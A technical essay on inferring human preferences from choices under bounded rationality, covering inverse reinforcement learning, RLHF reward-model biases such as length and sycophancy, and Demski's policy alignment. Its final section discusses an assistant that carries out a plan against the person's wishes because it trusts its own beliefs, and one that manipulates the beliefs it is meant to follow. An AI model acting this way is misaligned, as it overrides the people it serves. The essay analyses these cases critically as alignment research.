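The bounded choice rule is a planner with two settings, the action prior Q and the resource parameter α. An observer who assumes this rule excludes almost every other planner, leaving the ambiguity between prior and utility.

Versions of the three degenerate pairs still appear in the model. With a uniform prior, the observer infers that the commuter most wants whatever the commuter does most often, and with a prior equal to the choice frequencies, the observer infers that the commuter wants nothing. Since only the product αU appears in the rule, reversing the signs of both α and U leaves every choice probability the same. The observer rules out this last pair only by assuming that α is positive.

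The experiments that compare ordinary weeks with weeks of careful planning depend on the same assumption. Someone who believed that deliberation moves people away from what they want would draw the opposite conclusion from the same trips. Few people would find that belief plausible, but no record of choices can refute it.

### When the assumed form is wrong

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that outside very narrow domains nobody will ever have a model of human behaviour that is completely free of error. It therefore matters whether a mostly accurate model leads to a mostly accurate reward.

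Some errors do little harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a demonstrator whose choices are either more random or less random than the learner assumes. Within limits, the learned reward is then a multiple of the true one, so it ranks the options correctly. If the demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the goal, the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the demonstrator would.

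Other errors do more damage. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work on the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the action prior is uniform. Even with unlimited data, an observer who assumes this model is guaranteed to find the best behaviour only if the person already takes the best action more often than any other. The commuter who likes the bicycle best but takes it on only 10% of days does not meet this condition. The paper also cites Hong and colleagues (2023), who found that in problems with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

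Rare actions cause a similar problem in everyday choices. Suppose a commuter's utility for the bus is 20 below that for the car. With α = 1 and no habits, they would choose the bus about twice in a billion mornings. If they also board it by mistake once in a thousand mornings, the observer will estimate the gap as log 999, or 6.9. The model's predictions are wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the estimated gap is about a third of the true one. This error grows as the commuter's dislike of the bus increases.

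*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) studies systematic errors. Its simulated agents may have false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically, dividing the utility of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is a constant. Someone who discounts like this might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

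Suppose a doughnut is worth 5 on arrival and −3 one step later, for a total of 2, while a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 1 and then 3, for a total of 4. The doughnut shop is six steps away and the café is eight. With k = 1, the doughnut is worth 0.34 at the start and the café 0.41, so the agent sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 3.5 and the café 1.1, so the agent goes in. A naive agent doesn't foresee this change, but a sophisticated one does and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

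In one test by Evans and colleagues, an agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer route. Their model, which includes inconsistent discounting, gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model without inconsistent discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts, as will an observer who treats every departure from the best choice as random noise.

Evans and colleagues asked 50 people, and 54% thought the agent preferred the café. With a reported margin of 7 points, this is consistent with an even split, but it still contradicts the idea that people assume others prefer what they choose most. In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations of the two routes, and rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it highest. Human judges can show that a model shares people's normative assumptions, but not that those assumptions are true, and Evans and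 colleagues call for another standard.

*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) models people who plan with ready-made routines. Someone crossing a city might choose between walking and a taxi and never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle. The person applies the Boltzmann-rational rule to a list of routines and single steps. The observer sees only the steps and has to add up the probabilities of every combination of routines that could have produced them.

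The researchers tested the model on a simulated taxi driver in a grid of 25 squares. Most moves carried a penalty of 1, delivering a passenger earned 20, and up to five squares had no penalty for entering, perhaps because the driver enjoyed those streets. The observer had to infer from five trips which squares these were. The driver used routines, such as going to a familiar square near a landmark, that were helpful but not always the shortest way. When the observer did not know the routines and assumed only that there were up to three, the model gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, while the standard model gave it less than 0.03. In a version where the observer knew the routines, the probability the standard model gave to the true reward fell as the number of trips increased.

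The taxi driver followed Cundy and Filan's own model, so the model was bound to do well. Their other test used real players of Wikispeedia, a game of getting from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The observer saw a player's first few clicks and had to tell the player's target from another article at the same distance, so guessing would be right half the time. Cundy and Filan fitted their model to half of the games and tested it on the rest. Adding routines for reaching about 150 common articles, such as "United States" and "Europe", raised average accuracy from 62% to 66%. The gain is modest, but the game assigned each player a target, so the test measures how well the model recovers a real goal.

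Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, estimated the harm of treating people's errors as preferences. In their simulation, a system recommends one of 1,000 videos each day. Five numbers describe what a user enjoys, and another five describe which tricks, such as cliffhangers, work on them. Both sets affect the chance that the user watches a video to the end in the same way, so the viewing record does not show which five are the preferences. A system that knew all ten numbers and maximised viewing got users to finish 77% of its videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of −2.4. When a system instead picked the videos users would enjoy most, they finished 46% of them and their average score was about +3.

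### Learning the form of the errors

One way to reduce these mistakes is to model how a limited mind works. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* treats poor choices as the output of a planning algorithm stopped early, and infers both the goal and the stopping point. *More than Irrational*, from 2026, models people whose fading memory biases their beliefs, and estimates their memory limit as they act. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* infers the preferences of someone who is still learning what to do, under weaker assumptions than the Boltzmann-rational model.

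The observer can also choose the situations carefully. A commuter who leaves early whenever the forecast chance of a jam is above 20% must think that being late is four times as bad as arriving too soon. If the forecasts were always close to 0 or 100%, the observer could not find this threshold. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that preferences of this kind are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, and that the observer then need not assume the person decides optimally.

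Schwarzer and colleagues instead collect behaviour from people whose goals the observer already knows. They train a neural network to predict the reward of any given state from several examples of a person's behaviour. The network needs no model of how people plan, and the examples can include gestures as well as attempts to reach the goal. With enough data, the method infers rewards as accurately as the behaviour allows, and it did so on simulated robot tasks even when the demonstrations were very poor.

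This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because the known rewards provide the information that behaviour lacks. The method also requires people to make the same kinds of error later as in the training data. An observer could learn how people go wrong by paying volunteers to reach an office by nine as cheaply as possible. But paid volunteers may not struggle to get on a bicycle in the morning, so the network might never learn about the commuter's lack of willpower.

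### A fitting procedure

To fit the bounded model, an observer must first decide which errors to allow. The model could include only habit and limited deliberation, or also routines, false beliefs and inconsistent discounting. Each addition protects against one kind of mistake but gives the observer another way to explain the same trips.

The observer then has to fix or estimate the action prior and α. For the commuter who drives on 60% of days, takes the bus on 30% and cycles on 10%, the observer can set α to 1 in ordinary weeks, because this only sets the unit of utility. The observer then has to infer the prior from choices the commuter makes under different amounts of deliberation, or assume it.

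Next comes the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed choices. Write n(x) for the number of times the person chose x in some condition and P(x) for the model's probability of x there. The log-likelihood is the sum of n(x) · log P(x) over all actions and conditions. Suppose that on 20 mornings with careful planning, which doubles α, the commuter drives 4 times, takes the bus 8 times and cycles 8 times. The three priors that explained the ordinary week equally well now give different results:

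| Action prior (car, bus, bicycle) | Predictions with planning | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---:|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | −44.7 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | −30.1 |
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.17, 0.42, 0.42 | −21.2 |

If the three were equally probable beforehand, the last is now about 7,500 times as probable as the second.

The observer should not settle on a single utility function, but start with a probability distribution over many and update it with the likelihood. This distribution matters most when the data are ambiguous. In the ordinary week, the log odds of driving over cycling are log 6, or 1.79, and this total is the sum of a habit part and a preference part. Suppose the observer starts with independent normal distributions for the two parts, both centred on zero. The estimate of the preference then depends on how widely each distribution spreads:

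| Standard deviation for habit | Standard deviation for preference | Estimated preference for the car | Remaining standard deviation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.61 | 0.95 |

These figures assume that the observer knows the frequencies exactly. The observer's starting assumptions alone decide how to divide the 1.79.

After fitting the model, the observer should test it on conditions they left out. For example, they could fit it to dry weeks, both with and without planning, and to ordinary wet weeks, then predict what the commuter does in wet weeks with planning. Holding out some ordinary mornings is not enough, because all three priors predict those equally well. Even a successful prediction would not prove that the utilities are what the person wants. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing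 to quit. A model could correctly predict when this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

Finally, the observer should report how the utilities change under other priors. With the prior (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), the commuter prefers the bicycle to both the car and the bus. The preference over the car reverses only if the prior odds of driving over cycling are wrong by a factor of more than 15, while an error of a factor of 3 in the odds of taking the bus over cycling is enough to reverse the preference over the bus. An assistant could therefore be much more confident that the commuter prefers cycling to driving than that they prefer it to taking the bus.

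### Inverse bounded rational control

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, provide a worked-out method for decisions with several steps. The observer sets some of the model's quantities as a standard and infers the rest, and utility is usually part of the standard. So the method estimates how far a doctor falls short of pursuing a given goal, rather than what the doctor wants. They offer the result as an "as-if" interpretation and make no claim about what happens in the doctor's head.

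The agent in their model follows the choice rule, where the value of each action includes its future consequences. The parameter β tilts the agent's beliefs towards optimism or pessimism, and another parameter sets how readily those beliefs adapt to surprising evidence. To compute the likelihood, the observer works out what the agent would believe after each test result and adds up the log-probabilities of the actions the agent took. A sampling algorithm then finds the range of parameter values that fit.

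Jarrett and colleagues first tried this on simulated doctors, who could order another test or announce a diagnosis. Each test subtracted 1 from a doctor's score, a correct diagnosis added 10, and a wrong one subtracted 36. Each test was right 70% of the time. An unbiased doctor waited for three positive results before calling a patient ill. Two biased doctors tended to stop after two, one because it overrated the tests and the other because it needed less evidence to commit to a diagnosis.

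Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the doctors were rational, underestimated how much both minded mistakes. For each doctor, a wrong diagnosis was actually 3.6 times as bad as a correct one was good, but the method estimated ratios of 2.7 for one and 2.6 for the other. Inverse bounded rational control distinguished the two biases. But it was given the correct utility, so the test does not show that it could distinguish a doctor with either bias from one who really minds mistakes less.

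They then applied the method to records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, with data every six months. The clinicians' decision was whether to order an MRI scan. Jarrett and colleagues set the cost of a scan at 1 and the reward for becoming more than 90% certain of the patient's condition at 2.5, and estimated how optimistic the clinicians were. In the convention used here, where β = 0 is neutral, the results were:

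| Patients | β | Effect on the odds of a model that makes an action worth 2.5 more |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 0.26 | Multiplied by 1.9 |
| With the ApoE4 genetic risk factor | 0.0017 | Multiplied by 1.004 |
| Female | 0.0011 | Multiplied by 1.003 |
| Over 75 | 0.0004 | Multiplied by 1.001 |

The example recovered a bias in belief but no preferences. The clinicians seemed optimistic overall but almost perfectly neutral about the three groups at higher risk, which Jarrett and colleagues consider consistent with medical knowledge. The differences among those three groups are too small to matter in practice.

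The result also depends on what the observer fixed in advance. If clinicians value certainty more for patients at higher risk, but the model uses the same utility for everyone, the difference has to appear elsewhere in the model, such as in the estimated optimism. Jarrett and colleagues also used a uniform action prior, although they suggest elsewhere that clinical guidelines could serve as the prior. If guidelines recommend more scans for some groups, clinicians who follow them out of habit could look less optimistic about those patients. Refitting the model with the guidelines as the prior would show how much of the difference in optimism remains.

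## Fitting a reward model to human comparisons

Developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most widely used form of value learning. Raters see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward model, which scores answers, to many thousands of these choices, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The usual fitting method leaves out the action prior, so any habits of the raters become part of the reward.

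### The Bradley–Terry rule

Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry rule, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952, says that a rater picks A with probability

P(A) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

For example, if A's reward is higher by 1, raters pick A 73% of the time. The developer looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

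In the bounded model, a person picks A or B with probabilities proportional to Q(A) · exp(αU(A)) and Q(B) · exp(αU(B)). If the action prior is uniform, so that Q(A) = Q(B), it cancels and leaves the Bradley–Terry rule with r = αU.

Real verdicts can break the rule in several ways. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of rewards can explain. Raters also differ, and pairwise verdicts alone can't identify the different types of rater. But the fitted reward can be wrong even when all raters are identical and perfectly consistent.

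### When raters lean towards some answers

Suppose raters lean towards longer answers before weighing them, perhaps because length looks like thoroughness. Give each answer y a weight Q(y), so that a rater who did not deliberate would pick A over B with odds of Q(A) to Q(B). Taking logarithms of the choice rule gives

log(P(A)/P(B)) = α · (U(A) − U(B)) + log(Q(A)/Q(B)).

Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the left-hand side equals r(A) − r(B). With enough verdicts, the fitted reward is therefore

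r(y) = αU(y) + log Q(y) + constant.

Dividing the fitted reward by α puts it in units of utility and gives the true utility plus (1/α) · log Q(y), up to a constant. New verdicts from the same raters would not reveal the error, because moving the prior into the utility leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

For example, suppose α = 1 and two answers are equally good, but raters lean 2 to 1 towards the longer one. They pick it two-thirds of the time, and the fitted reward gap is ln 2, or 0.69. If the shorter answer were better by 0.5, they would still pick the longer one 55% of the time, and the reward model would wrongly rank the longer answer higher. With the same 0.5 difference but α = 3, they would pick the longer answer only 31% of the time.

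The formula assumes that the lean depends on the answer, not on its position. If raters lean 2 to 1 towards whichever answer appears first, the developer can show the answers in random order. A true gap of 1 is then estimated as about 0.90, but the ranking stays correct. Random order doesn't help against a lean towards length, because raters favour the longer answer in either position.

### Training on the fitted reward

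The developer next trains the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before this training. Write π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability, and w for the weight of the penalty. Training aims to maximise

Σ π(y) · r(y) − w · KL(π‖π_ref).

This is the free energy of the bounded model, with the reference model as the action prior, the learned reward as the utility and w as 1/α. The best possible π is therefore

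π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/w) / Z.

With w = 0.1, the reward gap of 0.69 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.69/0.1) = 2^10 = 1,024. If the reference model gave the two equally good answers equally often, training turns a 2-to-1 lean toward the longer one into a 1,024-to-1 lean, and the trained model gives the shorter one about one time in a thousand. When the shorter answer is better by 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the longer one by 6.9, whereas training on the raters' true utilities would have multiplied the odds of the shorter one by 148.

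The size of the rewards matters as well as their ranking. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving w, so two reward models that rank all answers identically can produce different language models.

### Recovering the reward from the trained model

Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = w · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + w · log Z.

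Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so anyone who knows w and can run both models can calculate the reward up to a constant for each prompt. Suppose w is 0.1, the reference model gives answer A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time, and the trained model gives A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. The trained model still gives B more often, but training has multiplied the odds of A by 6, so A's reward is higher than B's by 0.1 · log 6, or about 0.18.

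Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, uses this relation to skip the separate reward model. It substitutes the formula for r into the Bradley–Terry rule. The constant cancels because both answers have the same prompt, which leaves

P(A) = σ( w · [log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))] ),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The developer adjusts the language model directly until this formula fits the verdicts. In the length example, the verdicts are 2 to 1, so the bracket has to equal 0.69/0.1, and the odds of the longer answer again rise 1,024-fold. Direct preference optimisation removes a step from the training but keeps the assumption that raters have a uniform prior.

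The developer can run the language model's prior, but the raters' prior is unknown. The developer can recover the learned reward from the two models, but that reward still includes the raters' log Q. The recovery is exact only if training reaches the best possible π, which real training only approximates.

### Length and style

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train popular open reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. If these figures reflected only a lean toward structure and jargon, the reward gaps would be 0.64 and 0.18, and training with w = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the structured answer by about 600 and of the jargon-filled one by about 6.

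But the structured answers may also have been better. To separate structure from quality, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers so that mainly one feature changed, then asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models favoured lists about as often as people did. This doesn't show whether readers find lists useful or merely like how they look, so the observer still can't tell whether to count the preference as utility or as prior.

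The reward models were much further from people on other features. For jargon and for vague answers, they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Across all five features (the others were length and flattery), having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with human preferences but +0.36 with a reward model's. The raters' leanings alone cannot explain this difference. A reward model learns from limited data in which features occur together, so it can exaggerate a weak pattern or pick up one that people don't follow when they see the feature alone.

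*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics questions, where a correct answer can be short or long. An older model rewarded wordiness, while some of the latest ones penalised it.

### Agreement with the user

A rater may also lean towards answers that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to score how strongly answers agreed with users' claims in three datasets of human verdicts. The first three columns of figures show how often the preferred answer was more, equally or less agreeable than the other. The last two are calculated from them, for two answers that differ only in agreeableness:

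| Dataset | More | Equally | Less | Odds for the more agreeable answer | Change in odds after training (w = 0.1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 1.43 | × 35 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 1.43 | × 37 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.10 | × 2.7 |

Much of this preference is reasonable, since the gap between "more" and "less" was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact. The preference is more worrying when the user is wrong. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was +23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, but −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study diverse values. So if the gap reflects a prior, that prior depends on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to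 do.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when raters' comparisons make a language model more agreeable. They take prompts in which the user states a false belief, and average the log odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. If the average is positive and the Bradley–Terry rule fits, the learned reward favours agreement, and light training on that reward makes the model agree more. The average can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine correcting answers 60% of the time, but beats a tenth, excellent one only 1% of the time. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log odds are −0.09, so the reward favours correction.

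They then generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many such prompts and scored them with public reward models. On about 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. When a language model generated several answers and returned the one with the highest reward, generating more answers made it more agreeable on those prompts and less agreeable on the rest.

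Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because a rater who holds the mistaken belief will prefer answers that confirm it. The rater's choice then reflects a false belief about the world, and longer deliberation might not change that choice.

### Subtracting the bias

If the developer knew log Q, they could subtract it from the reward. In practice they have to choose a feature and decide how much of its effect is bias. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) splits the reward into a quality part and a length part and also balances the training data by length. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing agreement. Applied to the length example, their formula gives a penalty of 0.69 on the longer answer. But this penalty would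 remove the whole reward gap whether the gap came from habit or from a real preference for detail. The penalty is easier to defend for agreement with false beliefs, where the developer already knows the answer should not agree.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training examples in which the rejected answer had more of the unwanted feature. The reward models' disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness but only 3.4 for length. For structure, where the models had already matched people well, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

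Removing one bias can also make another problem worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with increasing penalties on length:

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The penalized model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have counted the correction as a success. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set. The developer also has to examine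 the newly trained model's answers. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence of this kind.

### Parameters for each rater

The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes several methods that give each rater their own resource parameter, and notes that one number per rater, fixed in all contexts, is a crude summary. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a version that allows negative values, for raters who systematically pick the worse answer. Since α and U can again change sign together, the developer has to assume that some raters mean well. *PEBS* (2026) instead adjusts for how each rater uses the rating scale, because pooling everyone fits an average rater who may not resemble any actual rater.

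Fitting a separate α for each rater does not remove a shared lean, because α only multiplies differences in utility, but it could help a developer who also added the lean to the model. Suppose again that the shorter answer is better by 0.5 and everyone leans 2 to 1 towards the longer one. Raters with α = 1 pick the longer answer 55% of the time, while more careful raters, with α = 3, pick it 31% of the time. That difference is evidence that the shorter answer is better. The method is the same as comparing ordinary weeks with weeks of careful planning, but it compares different people, so it works only if careful and careless raters want the same things and have the same lean.

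Measuring agreement between raters does not reveal a bias they all share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about working conditions that affect many raters at once. If fatigue makes everyone favour the longer answer, they will agree more often, and a quality check based on agreement will give their data a higher score.

### Response times

Raters tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, apply the kind of evidence-accumulation model that Chen and Krajbich used. Record a verdict for A as +1 and one for B as −1, and put the two decision thresholds at +1 and −1. If the rater starts halfway between them, then

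reward gap = average verdict / average response time.

Response times add most when nearly everyone picks the same answer, since the verdicts alone then say little about the size of the gap.

Response times also help when raters disagree. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 4. B is better by 0.5 on average, but under the Bradley–Terry rule raters pick A 52% of the time, so a pooled reward model favours A. The second group would decide faster, which would show that their preference is stronger. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that response times can recover the average preference even if each anonymous rater gives only one verdict, provided all raters have the same thresholds. They tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between money now and more money later. Its estimates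 had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true average preference, where 1 means exactly the same direction, but estimates from choices alone already reached about 0.993.

Both methods assume that the rater starts halfway between the thresholds, so neither allows for a lean towards one answer. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the rater starts a third of the way from the middle to the threshold for the longer one. They pick the longer answer two-thirds of the time, so the average verdict is 1/3, and the average response time is 8/9. The formula gives a reward gap of 0.375, though the true gap is zero. Verdicts alone would give 0.347 on the same scale, so using response times makes the error slightly larger.

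The developer could still detect the lean from response times by estimating starting points, as Chen and Krajbich did. With a neutral start, a rater takes equally long on average to pick either answer for a given reward gap. With the biased start, picking the longer answer takes 0.74 units of time on average, and picking the shorter one 1.19. The developer could use this difference to estimate the starting point, then subtract that starting point from the average verdict before dividing, which gives the correct gap of zero. They would also have to allow for reading time.

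Response times from rating work can be too noisy to use. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried them on 227 crowdworkers' comparisons of language-model answers and found no benefit, possibly because the workers also had to answer other questions about each pair. Using agreement among four raters to measure preference strength raised the reward model's score on a standard benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. But raters can also agree because they share a leaning, even without a strong preference.

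### Feedback as a channel of limited capacity

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) applies bounded rationality to how much information raters can convey. In this analysis, a person's values produce an internal judgement, which then produces the feedback. Each stage can carry only so much information, and the capacity C is the smaller of the two limits.

Suppose a learner has to work out which of M equally likely targets a person has in mind, where a target is whatever the person wants in that case. Acting on the right target costs nothing and acting on a wrong one costs 1. Cao proves that the average loss is at least

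1 − (C + log 2) / log M.

If the feedback is a single choice between two answers, C is at most log 2. With 1,024 possible targets, the learner's average loss is then at least 0.8. The number of training labels does not appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot overcome this limit.

The conclusion depends on each piece of feedback in Cao's model concerning a new target, so a larger dataset teaches the learner how people express themselves but adds nothing about the target at hand. If one person answered several questions about the same target, the information would add up, and ten perfect yes-or-no answers could identify one target out of 1,024. The bound also assumes that each action suits at most one target and that the targets don't depend on the context the learner can see. Cao also derives an upper limit on the loss under further assumptions, including that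 the training data come from the same mix of targets. Cao does not measure the capacity of real raters but calls doing so a priority for future work.

Cao suggests that once a learner has extracted all the useful information from feedback, further training fits quirks of the feedback, which could explain flattery. The length example shows that a reward model can fit such quirks much earlier. It learns the 2-to-1 lean from the same verdicts it uses to learn about quality, however much information those verdicts carry.

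## Choosing what an assistant should do with the estimate

After all this work, an observer usually still has several plausible combinations of habit, belief and preference. An assistant that books the commuter's travel has to act anyway, and it has four main options:

1. Maximise the estimated utility, using its own beliefs about the roads.
2. Do what the commuter would want it to do, going by the commuter's own beliefs and utilities.
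3. Imitate the commuter, habits included.
4. Act only when every plausible combination recommends the same thing, and otherwise leave the choice to the commuter.

### Acting on the person's own beliefs

Abram Demski proposed the second option in *Policy Alignment*, after telling Stuart Armstrong that an AI system could learn a person's utility function and maximise it without being fully aligned with them. Armstrong asked for specific examples. To keep human error out of the argument, Demski assumes a perfectly rational person with beliefs p and utilities U. After observing some evidence e, the assistant should take the action a that maximises

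Σ p(s | the assistant does a after observing e) · U(s),

where the sum runs over complete states of the world s. An assistant that maximises utility under its own beliefs uses the same formula with its own probabilities in place of p.

Demski's criterion does not require the observer to separate beliefs from utilities. The sum is the person's utility for the news that the assistant does a after observing e. The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation changes beliefs and utilities together but never changes how the person ranks pieces of news, so the best action stays the same. Suppose the commuter thinks a new route would get them to work early 60% of the time and late 40% of the time. If early, on-time and late arrivals are worth 1, 0 and −1, the route is worth 0.2. The transformed pair used earlier makes the commuter more optimistic and more averse to lateness, so the chances become 82% and 18% and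 the route is worth 0.18. Under either pair, the route beats arriving on time, so the assistant books it. An assistant that combined its own probabilities with the commuter's utilities would first have to know which pair is correct.

Demski's most practical example is a plan that nobody has tested. The assistant expects it to go well, the person expects it to go badly, and there is no time to find out who is right. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure −10, compared with doing nothing. The person puts the chance of failure at 0.5 and the assistant puts it at 0.01:

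- By the person's beliefs, the plan is worth 0.5 · 1 − 0.5 · 10 = −4.5.
- By the assistant's beliefs, it is worth 0.99 · 1 − 0.01 · 10 = 0.89.

An assistant that relies on its own beliefs carries out the plan against the person's wishes, and a policy-aligned one does not. Demski thinks the policy-aligned assistant is right, but grants that a good value learner might have set up safeguards earlier because people want a say in big decisions about their future.

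The numbers support Demski only if the assistant's beliefs are open to doubt. Holding back loses 0.89 if the assistant's estimate is correct, and going ahead loses 4.5 if the person's is correct. Going ahead is therefore better only if one is more than 83% sure that the assistant's estimate is correct. An assistant with a long record of accurate forecasts about similar plans might earn that much confidence, but a new one would not.

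Another example comes from updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses its whole policy using its initial beliefs, whatever it learns later. In the example, a reliable predictor bases a game on a distant digit of pi. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks for £10. If it is even, the predictor pays £1,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the £10. To a person who doesn't know the digit, a policy of paying is worth £495 on average. An assistant that started out knowing the digit was odd would refuse to pay, although the person would want it to. Demski admits that this example won't convince anyone who thinks one should never pay in such games, but the untested plan does not depend on whether one should pay.

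### Objections to policy alignment

Demski argues that an assistant that has to follow a person's beliefs can still use what it knows, even though people's beliefs are often poor. Those beliefs include views about how to respond to evidence, so the assistant will mostly behave as if the person had seen what it has seen. Suppose the assistant runs a trial of the plan and gets a result that the person would consider 99 times as likely if the plan will succeed as if it will fail. Seeing that result would raise the person's odds of success from 1:1 to 99:1, so the assistant can go ahead even if the person never reads the results. If the person trusts some forecasting method more than their own judgement, the assistant can use that method.

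This reply works for a rational person, but real people's beliefs contradict one another. Demski accepts that the assistant would have to work out which beliefs are mistaken, just as a value learner has to with preferences. Policy alignment avoids the ambiguity between belief and utility but not the problem of human error.

Rohin Shah was the commenter who thought an assistant should buy a lottery ticket it knows will win, even against the person's wishes. In *Alignment Newsletter #13* (2018), Shah disagreed with Demski's post but suspected a misunderstanding. Shah read the post as favouring imitation over inverse reinforcement learning, two approaches that differ when the AI system and the person know different things.

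According to Demski, whether the assistant should buy the ticket depends on how much the person trusts its beliefs about lotteries. If they consider those beliefs accurate, they will like a policy of buying tickets in such cases, and the assistant will buy. If they don't, they have no reason to want the ticket, and Demski thinks it would be unwise to build an assistant that acts in ways people have good reason to think unreliable.

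The amount of trust required depends on the stakes. Suppose a ticket costs £2, the prize is £1 million and the person values money in proportion to its amount. They should want the ticket if they think the assistant has more than a 1 in 500,000 chance of being right. For the untested plan, the threshold is 83%. The criterion would therefore permit the purchase in nearly every realistic version of Shah's example but still block the plan.

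Shah suggested restating Demski's claim as "even assuming we know the true utility function, optimizing it is hard". Demski partly agreed, but stressed that an assistant can only maximise *expected* utility, which is a poor substitute for utility when the beliefs behind it are bad. Shah would be happy with an assistant that had the true utility function and perfectly accurate beliefs, even if it couldn't justify them, but didn't think this was practical. Demski replied that people would have no reason to trust such an assistant unless it could explain, in terms they understood, why its beliefs must be right.

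Shah also asked how a policy-aligned assistant could do better than the person. It might explain a plan and persuade them to accept it, but then it would have changed the beliefs and utilities it was supposed to follow. Shah worried about aligning an assistant to something it can manipulate. Demski's formula partly prevents this because it evaluates each action by the person's present beliefs and utilities, so later approval does not by itself make an action score higher.

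Another commenter objected that such an assistant would never give a specific surprising answer, because the person's present beliefs imply that the answer is probably wrong. Demski had suggested that the assistant could use a program the person trusts to solve planning problems and then tell them the results, and promised to try to prove this. Trust seems to resolve the commenter's case too, because a person who doesn't expect any particular answer can still approve a policy of reporting whatever the program finds. But Demski concedes that people can easily trust the wrong program.

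The assistant also needs beliefs of its own, if only to estimate what the person believes and wants. Demski considers this use of its beliefs less dangerous than acting on them directly. The assistant would carry out the untested plan only if it were wrong about whether the person objects, which is usually easier to find out than whether the plan will work. It might also let people stop a plan it thinks is good, because it knows they want to be able to stop it, though Demski does not claim that it must.

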